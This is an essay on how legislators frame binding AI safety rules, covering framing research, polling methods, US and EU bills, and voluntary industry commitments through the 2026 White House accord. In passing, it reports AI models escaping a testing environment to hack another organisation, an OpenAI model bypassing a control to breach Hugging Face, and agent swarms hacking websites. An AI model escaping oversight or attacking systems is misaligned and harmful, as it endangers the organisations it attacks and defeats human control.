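# How legislators justify mandatory AI safety rules and how those framings affect support

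## Binding rules, frames and how support is measured

Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed, and in some places passed, laws that impose safety duties on companies developing artificial intelligence (AI). These duties are binding rules, meaning that a government or court can enforce them. The usual alternative is a voluntary commitment, a public safety promise that a company can break without legal penalty. Legislators who favor binding rules tend to argue that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can oversee it and that the public cannot rely on those companies to check themselves. Opponents argue that such rules would slow a valuable technology or come too early. How each side presents its case may affect what voters think, which bills other legislators support and what becomes law. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but campaigners and politicians assert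 many more.

Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, made both of the usual arguments for binding rules in a newsletter post of September 13, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that AI was advancing "far more rapidly than we originally assumed it would" and that developers were losing control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. He also recalled that Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves on social media and had failed. He wanted a law to put independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that had not agreed to have them, because "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it."

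House Speaker Mike Johnson gave what amounted to a reply sixteen days later, when he appeared before the press with AI executives who had met President Trump at the White House. He pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Johnson presented restraint as the safeguard, whereas Schiff had warned of the danger of inaction.

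### Kinds of binding rule

Schiff's monitors are one of several duties that a law could impose. The main kinds are these, with examples from federal proposals of 2026:

- Disclosure: under the FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it in July, developers of very large models would owe transparency reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill.
- Incident reporting: the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers report incidents and preserve forensic records of them, as Rep. Lieu's office (2026) explained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*.
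- Required testing: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- Approval before release: Schiff's own MONITOR Act would forbid a company to release an advanced model without approval.
- Liability: Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has pitched a bill to make technology firms answerable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).
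- Shutdown powers: the AI Kill Switch Act would oblige developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

Most of these duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, though each law sets its own definition. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines one as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps). Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, entirely exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less. The California and New York laws use revenue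 only to identify large developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The definition of catastrophic risk also varies. Broadly, it means the risk of mass death or very large damage, including from AI that escapes human control. The two state laws count only harm from a single incident, while the federal draft has no such limit. Speeches and poll questions seldom include such details, so two people who both favor "AI safety rules" may have quite different laws in mind.

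Federal bills often also include preemption, a provision that overrides state laws on the same subject and places no duty on developers. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI firms and a government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state law on three specific functions while leaving states free to regulate deployment. By December, none of the three leading bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

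In debates over preemption, word choice can also change how state AI laws come across. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters welcoming uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork." According to the Congressional Record (2025), a senator opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation said in June 2025 that states "must have the right to be able to legislate" when they see harm. "Patchwork" makes state laws sound like a nuisance, while "right" makes them sound like a protection.

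### What a frame is

*Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gives the definition of framing that later researchers cite most often. In his account, framing an issue means picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them "more salient," or more noticeable, to promote a certain reading of it. That reading can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

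Schiff's post has all four parts. In Schiff's view, the problem is a technology that is advancing faster than its makers can control it and that threatens safety, national security and the economy. The cause is that Congress leaves private companies to regulate themselves. The moral judgement falls mainly on legislators, who failed over social media and "cannot fail here." The remedy is a law that requires independent monitors for every company.

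Johnson's two words contain much less, suggesting a problem (a hasty response) and a remedy (patience) without assigning blame. Entman allowed that a frame in a particular text need not contain all four parts. The FRONTIER Act's own sponsors made a fuller case for restraint in their publicity. The press release from Rep. Obernolte's office praised the bill for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape." Here the problem is the time that small firms lose, the cause is rules that apply too widely, the judgement is that the red tape is "unnecessary", and the remedy is to confine the duties to companies that spend heavily on AI.

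So a frame is separate from a position. The sponsors of a binding rule used a frame that opponents of binding rules also use, and they used it to argue for a narrower rule. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, similarly appealed to speed to defend the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in a quote that Rep. Lieu's office included in its announcement.

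A speaker's omissions matter as much as the points they include. Schiff acknowledges in the post that regulation could lock in monopolies or cede ground to China, but doesn't say what the monitors would cost or who would employ them. Readers who have never thought about monitors are unlikely to raise those questions themselves. Entman argued more generally that most people are not well informed or attentive enough on most political matters to fill such gaps, though someone with firm prior convictions may reject a frame outright.

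The dispute between Schiff and Johnson is part of a wider one. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 57 interviews with AI professionals with a text analysis of about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. They found three main debates in which people use rival frames of AI: how developers make it, what sort of mind it has, and how people should use it, especially whether to slow or speed up its development. In Europe, Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, used a language model to sort European Parliament debates on AI into frames such as risks, benefits and effects on work, with researchers correcting the categories. Such studies can identify the frames politicians and journalists use, but can't establish whether anyone changed their mind.

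### Two kinds of framing

Researchers distinguish equivalence framing, which puts the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which stresses different facts.

The best-known test of equivalence framing, which Entman recounts, is by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. In the next experiment, they described the same option as 400 people dying, and only 22 percent chose it. The certain outcome is the same under either wording, and the gamble still saves 200 people on average, so the wording alone accounts for the drop of 50 percentage points.

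To illustrate emphasis framing, Entman cited survey research on AIDS by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the survey question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two versions brought different, real considerations to mind.

An equivalence frame for AI might describe the same model as having "refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests" or "complied with 5 of 100." Legislators nearly always use emphasis framing instead, with one talking about AI agents that escape control and another about small firms and paperwork. People are being inconsistent if their opinions shift between two equivalent wordings, but some who change their minds after a speech about escaped agents may have learned something, which is a sensible reason to do so. Most experiments on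 AI messages cannot fully separate the effect of emphasis from that of new information.

### How researchers measure support

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by presenting an issue one way instead of another. Finding a frame in a speech doesn't prove that it had such an effect because, as Entman pointed out, a frame's influence depends on what listeners already believe. De Vreese's *News framing* therefore separates frame-building, the process by which frames emerge, from frame-setting, the interplay between frames and what an audience already thinks. The methods below mostly concern frame-setting, and they differ considerably in what they can show.

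An opinion poll asks a sample of people what they think at one moment. With a random sample of 1,000, the result is usually within about three percentage points of the figure for the whole population. Politicians use these figures as arguments. Rep. Lieu's office, for instance, cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability. These figures measure agreement with a policy as the question describes it, so a different description might produce a different result. Entman argued that if three ways of framing one issue draw 40, 50 and 60 percent approval, nobody can say which is the public's real opinion without first agreeing on which frame is the fairest.

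In a forced choice, people pick between two stated policies, such as "require safety tests even if new models arrive later" and "let companies set their own tests so that new models arrive sooner." Their answers show which way they lean when they cannot have both benefits. The result depends heavily on who wrote the two options, and a legislature usually has more than two.

To test whether a message changes opinion, researchers can run a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different messages, or no message, and then ask everyone the same question. Suppose that 1,000 people read a neutral description of a testing rule and 55 percent support it, while another 1,000 read the same description with a passage about escaped AI agents and 62 percent support it. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so the estimated effect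 of the passage is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would be nearly 14 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance. Even a large survey experiment is limited because it measures opinion minutes after people read a message that they might have skipped in ordinary life, usually without showing them an opposing argument.

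A conjoint experiment randomizes the policy instead of the message. People choose between two packages whose features vary at random, such as who tests the models, what the penalty is and whether the law preempts state rules. If packages with government testing win 56 percent of the time and those with company testing win 44 percent, government testing adds 12 points to a package's chances, averaged over the other features. Researchers can learn from this which parts of a bill attract or repel people, but not whether a majority wants the bill, because a package can win by being less unpopular than its rival.

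Campaigns also use dial tests, in which a small group listens to a message and turns a dial up or down as their reactions change. The readings help a speechwriter find the sentence where listeners became less favorable. A dial test is a poor guide to national opinion because it has only a few dozen participants and normally no comparison group. It also doesn't measure whether the reaction lasts.

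Field experiments come closest to real politics. Researchers might send a letter about an AI bill to randomly chosen households, or a briefing to randomly chosen legislative offices, and later compare the recipients' behavior with everyone else's. They can measure actions, such as a call to a senator or a vote, and recipients get the message while everything else in their lives competes for their attention. However, these experiments are expensive, and their effects are often too small to detect without very large samples.

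None of these measures of agreement captures salience, which in public opinion research means how important people think an issue is compared with others. (Entman used the word differently, for the prominence of a piece of information in a text.) Imagine a district of 1,000 voters in which 800 support mandatory testing of AI models and 200 oppose it. When asked which issue will decide their vote, 950 name prices, health care or something else, and 50 name AI. Of those 50, 20 support the rule and 30 oppose it. A poll would correctly report 80 percent support, but a representative who votes for the rule stands to gain 20 votes and lose 30.

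A different problem is that a change in support after a speech may have other causes. Suppose an August poll finds 60 percent support for a testing rule, a senator gives a widely reported speech in September, and a poll the following week finds 68 percent. The speech may have caused the increase, but an AI accident that week, a change in the question's wording or a signal from party leaders could equally explain it, and sampling error alone could account for about 4 of the 8 points. Schiff began the September post by mentioning "a lot of news and warnings this week," so any poll taken just afterward would have reflected both the news and his argument. A survey experiment run that same week could separate the two effects. If the rule had the support of 68 percent of people who read the speech and 67 percent of those who did not, the speech would have added about one point, and something else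 would explain the rest of the increase.

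## The argument that AI is deployed faster than it is overseen

Legislators who want binding rules usually begin with speed. Few of them set out their reasoning in steps, but their speeches and letters, taken together, contain this argument:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities and users very quickly.
2. No public body can inspect the most capable systems or stop a dangerous one.
3. Serious harm may therefore arrive before the law can respond.
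4. So legislators should pass binding rules now.

The evidence for the premises is uneven, and the last step needs more support than most speakers give it.

### The evidence for the premises

To support the first premise, legislators often cite their own surprise. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hawley remarked that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet reached the public's attention. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). His remark shows how fast attention grew, but it is only indirect evidence of what the models could do. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, gave a better reason that July. He said the pace was accelerating because chips were becoming faster and more plentiful and algorithms more effective.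 He added that some witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers within two years, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

The claim about inspection is the stronger half of the second premise. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do." House members wrote to Speaker Johnson, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, that models at the AI company Anthropic had left a testing environment and hacked another organization on three occasions, and that the company took months to notice. If so, the case is better evidence for independent inspection than for a duty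 to report incidents, because the company could not have reported the incidents until it noticed them.

The claim that no public body can stop a dangerous AI system is doubtful, at least in the United States. In 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company disabled both for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Some senators worried that the executive branch was using such powers too freely. In a letter of August 4, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) warned that developers and customers could not plan if the government might restrict a model under "non-public requirements at any time and with no notice." The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks what process and standards the administration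 uses to decide that a model is too risky.

It would be more accurate to say that the government can stop some models but has no regular way to find out which ones it should stop, and no public standard for deciding. This claim is less dramatic than saying that nobody is in charge, but it still supports legislation, because a law could require developers to hand over the evidence and could set the standard.

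As evidence for the third premise, legislators cite Congress's own record. Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, told the May 2023 hearing that the Senate's founders had meant it to "slow things down," and that his committee had just dealt with the abuse of children on social media after almost two decades. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said in April 2026 that he had no faith in Congress to set common-sense limits on AI, and imagined that "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire" (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). In November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told his party's leaders in a letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI to help it keep up (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

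There is good evidence that the law is slow, but it is only a forecast that serious harm will come first. How much this should worry legislators depends on the harm. If a hiring program discriminates, a late law can still stop the practice and compensate some of the victims. Hickenlooper was writing about consequences "both profound and irreversible," and a late law would do little about those. The argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risk than for most of the everyday harms that legislators mention alongside it.

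### The Hawley–Blumenthal letter

Hawley and Blumenthal made this argument briefly in September 2026, when they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their AI evaluation bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the letter. The senators wrote that recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents hacked public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure." They added that Congress could not delay "much longer" and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

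The incidents support the claims about ability and harm, the remark about evaluations addresses the lack of public oversight, and the warning about delay is the conclusion. The senators had argued more cautiously when they introduced the bill in September 2025. Hawley said then that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" and that testing would leave Congress "better informed" (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). By 2026 they were presenting the danger as proven, but they were asking for a vote on the same bill.

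The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

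These provisions directly address the lack of inspection, but they do much less to stop a dangerous system, because the ban on release applies only to developers that refuse to take part or supply information. A company could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model was dangerous, and still lawfully release the model. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. Its duties could apply to a model still in development, but the ban on release would not cover a model that escaped during the company's own tests, as Anthropic's reportedly did.

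Supporters value the bill mainly as a way for the government to learn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the bill for providing the "situational awareness" that officials need in a fast-changing field. That is a sound reason to pass it, but a more modest one than the letter's talk of havoc suggests.

### The comparison with social media

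Both senators had been making this case since 2023. Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written when he asked how he would begin. The first sentence, evidently a stock line by then, was "Too often, we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation." Blumenthal then made the same point himself, saying that Congress had faced a similar choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment," and that predators and toxic content had reached children as a result.

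Blumenthal repeated the comparison with social media at each of the next two hearings. In July he said that Congress must not repeat its mistake of delaying and ignoring the danger, and he described the safety promises that seven companies had just made to the White House as unenforceable. In September he warned that if "we let this horse get out of the barn," AI would be harder to contain than social media. He hoped to have legislation by the end of that year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. *Oversight of AI*, the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of the May hearing, attributed the push for regulation to the technology's speed "coupled with senatorial regret over past failures." Schiff expressed the same regret three years later.

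The comparison is hard to dispute as evidence that Congress acts late, but it is weaker evidence that an early law would have prevented the harm. In 2005 few legislators could have described what social media would do to teenagers, and a law written then might have dealt with the wrong problems. Congress had also already passed one early law, Section 230, in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. It shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. Blumenthal himself named it at the May hearing as a past mistake to avoid, and Congress has found it very difficult to change. This history suggests that early decisions about a technology last a long time, which is a reason to make them carefully as well as soon.

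### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. Oil companies and car makers had designed their products around it long before governments acted against it.

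Legislators who cite social media are describing the late stage of a technology's development. Hawley described the early stage in May 2023, when he asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb and said, "I don't know the answer to that question." Legislators have the most power to steer AI at that stage, when they know least about which direction to choose.

The Collingridge dilemma is sometimes used to argue for early regulation, but it supports caution about regulating in ignorance just as much. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and watching closely for signs that they were wrong. Applied to AI law, this advice would count against both leaving companies alone until their products are widespread and passing a detailed statute that only another statute could correct.

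### Speed as a reason to wait

Opponents of early rules can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. If AI changes quickly, a detailed rule will soon be out of date, and companies may spend effort complying with requirements that no longer make anyone safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that "overly prescriptive legislation" could become "safety theater," and prefers to start with transparency laws that would supply evidence for stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replies that Amodei also expects very powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for governments to pass one law, study the results and pass another.

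Caution also has some academic support. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who had studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Parinandi agreed that the technology was moving much faster than policy, but said that regulators do better when they can foresee a rule's effects and know what the public wants. He said they had "super incomplete information" about AI.

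The European Union's AI Act is the best real test of these arguments, because the EU started early.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts a version with duties for makers of foundation models, the large models that underlie many products |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text with a separate chapter on general-purpose models |
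| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models take effect |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce those duties, including through fines |

The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its intended use. It would have banned a few uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, since the same model could write a poem or rank résumés. National governments had drafted some provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but they left most of the detail for later. After its release, legislators added rules for the models themselves. All providers must document their models, and providers of the most capable ones must also evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

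The timing of the EU's AI Act favors legislating early over waiting. Supporters of waiting can point out that the first draft missed what soon became the most important product in the field, but a bill was already before the Parliament when ChatGPT arrived, so legislators could amend it instead of starting from nothing. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began five years and three months after the proposal. Had the Commission waited for ChatGPT and then moved at the same rate, enforcement would have begun in 2028, although alarmed legislators might have worked faster. Even with the early start, the first enforcement powers over models of ChatGPT's kind came more than three and a half years after its release.

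### Rules that legislators can update

The usual answer to outdated rules is to put general duties in the statute and let a regulator revise the details. A law might require a developer to assess and reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon, without naming the test. If researchers find a better test, the regulator can adopt it and the duty stays the same. The final EU Act works partly this way. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that figure without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object.

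The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has some similar features. The Energy Department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the definition of a covered model is much harder to revise. The Secretary of Energy could propose replacing the 10²⁶ threshold, but the change would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This is an odd choice in a bill whose sponsors complain about congressional delay. Developers are getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold could soon miss dangerous models.

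Testing before release would also miss problems that appear only in use. A duty to report incidents after release, which the bill does not contain, would help the government keep learning as AI changes.

Flexible rules leave companies unsure what the regulator will demand next year. The senators who objected to non-public requirements in August 2026 were complaining about an extreme case of this uncertainty. A regulator can reduce it by publishing its standards and giving notice of changes, though both take time. And if nobody knows which tests predict danger, even an updatable rule will start with poor ones. The speed argument therefore best supports duties that produce information, such as disclosure, testing and incident reporting. A legislator who wants to require approval before release must also argue that the regulator would already know enough to tell a safe model from a dangerous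 one.

### Whether institutions set the pace

The first premise does not distinguish growth in AI's abilities from growth in its use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. A hospital that could buy a better diagnostic model tomorrow would still have to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the spread of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind innovation.

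If Kapoor and his coauthors are right, legislators have more time than they might infer from a chart of model abilities, at least for harms that depend on organizations adopting AI. This argument applies less to the incidents that Hawley and Blumenthal cite, because an agent can break into a website whose owner has not adopted AI, and a single developer can release a model to millions of people in a day. Kapoor and his coauthors still want serious reform of institutions and a much greater effort to make society resilient to AI's risks, and they treat the possibility that AI will speed up its own development as a question that needs evidence. They disagree with Blumenthal mainly about where the danger will appear first, and so about which institutions most urgently need new powers.

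### What the public thinks about the pace

Most Americans accept the first premise and also think the pace is excessive. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow.

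This concern predated that month's news. In February, 63 percent had said that AI was advancing too quickly and 19 percent that the pace was about right, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The similarity between Pew's 63 percent and AP-NORC's 64 percent does not prove that opinion stayed the same, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure," while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, majorities of Democrats (71 percent), independents (59 percent) and Republicans (66 percent) said "too quickly." The Republican figure is 12 points above AP-NORC's, but the pollsters and questions differed, so the gap cannot show that Republicans changed their minds over the summer.

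People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a binding rule or having a view on whether the government can inspect a model. The AP-NORC poll provides slightly more direct evidence of support for rules, since about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Many voters may therefore agree with Blumenthal about the speed of AI and with Frost about Congress.

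## The argument that companies cannot be left to check themselves

The other common argument for binding rules is that companies cannot be trusted to check themselves. Legislators often make it in a single sentence, as Schiff did when he dismissed self-regulation, but it usually contains three claims, each calling for a different kind of law.

One claim is that companies break their promises. If so, a legislature can attach penalties to those promises. Another claim is that nobody outside a company can tell whether it has kept its promises, which would be a problem even if every company were honest. This claim supports audits, because a regulator cannot punish a breach it cannot see. Finally, some critics say that a company is at a competitive disadvantage if it keeps a promise its rivals ignore, which is a reason for common standards that bind all of them.

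Suppose two developers have each promised three months of safety testing before every release. If both keep the promise, each earns $10 billion. If one skips the tests, it takes customers from the other and earns $14 billion, while its rival earns $5 billion. If both skip them, each earns $7 billion. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both tested. A guaranteed fine of $5 billion would reverse this, since a company that skipped the tests while its rival tested would keep only $9 billion. But if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the expected fine would fall to $2.5 billion, and skipping the tests while a rival tested would be profitable again. The fine therefore works only if inspectors reliably catch violations and it applies to both companies.

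### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The companies' promises included labeling AI-generated content, publicly reporting their systems' flaws and having security testing "carried out in part by independent experts," O'Brien and Miller reported.

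Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that the companies already tested their models before release, and that their pledge did not specify what the tests would involve or who would run them. The White House also had no exact plan for enforcing the pledge. Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use every federal lever but added that "we do need legislation," according to Michigan Public (2023).

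*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of sixteen companies, including Apple, which had signed the commitments in 2024. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The average for the promise to protect model weights from theft was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

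Those zeros are weak evidence that eleven companies broke a promise, because the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, partly because the details could help a thief. The study is much better evidence that careful outsiders could not confirm that the companies had kept their promise.

Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks defining when a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen of the twenty companies had published one by that spring. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft in time for the summit, then missed its own deadline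 for the final version by about three months.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure the quality of the frameworks, so a company with a vague framework could easily do everything it had promised and still score badly.

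Vague commitments also make it hard to prove that a company has broken them. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and not publishing safety information until weeks later. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was honoring its commitments. A fine would not have settled this dispute without a definition of what counts as a release.

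The evidence on competition is thinner, but some of it comes from OpenAI, which revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI thus came close to admitting that a company may not keep a safety promise that a competitor ignores. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster model testing, and that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Competition may have caused the rush, but a company can also hurry for its own reasons.

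The record best supports the claim about verification. Some companies missed deadlines or published late, but for many of the 2023 promises, nobody outside the companies knows whether they kept them.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explained in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarized:

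- internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and to prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any faults
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors

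Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but announced no way to enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility of a law, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Several of these practices were already in place at the six companies and had not always worked. Deutscher noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. This was a failure of an existing control rather than a broken promise. Penalties might make a company try harder to build good controls, but they would not give it the knowledge to do so.

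The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

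The auditors are the accord's main improvement on the 2023 commitments, because they could examine controls that the public cannot see. However, each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but Congress created a board to inspect those auditors in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals.

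The accord does less to address competition. Its six signatories include some of the industry's fiercest rivals, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one." But any signatory can leave, and the accord does not bind companies that have not signed, including Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments.

The federal government had already relied on developers to volunteer for testing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which the government could vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agreed, according to Newsday (2026). An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Hawley said in September that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but wanted "a little more process around it" so that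 it would continue. His bill with Blumenthal would make this kind of testing compulsory.

### The demand for enforceable standards

Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, responded the day after the companies signed. At a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, he said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments, and that it had to make sure they were "not just empty declarations," Roll Call reported. Kim was talking about enforcement, the natural remedy for broken promises. He did not need to show that the six signatories would break theirs, because a legislator can reasonably want a penalty in place before the first breach.

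Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had gone further in a floor speech on September 15, two weeks before the accord. She urged colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants" and called for "strong federal standards" with independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Her proposal addresses both verification and competition, since a federal standard would bind companies that had promised nothing. She also opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

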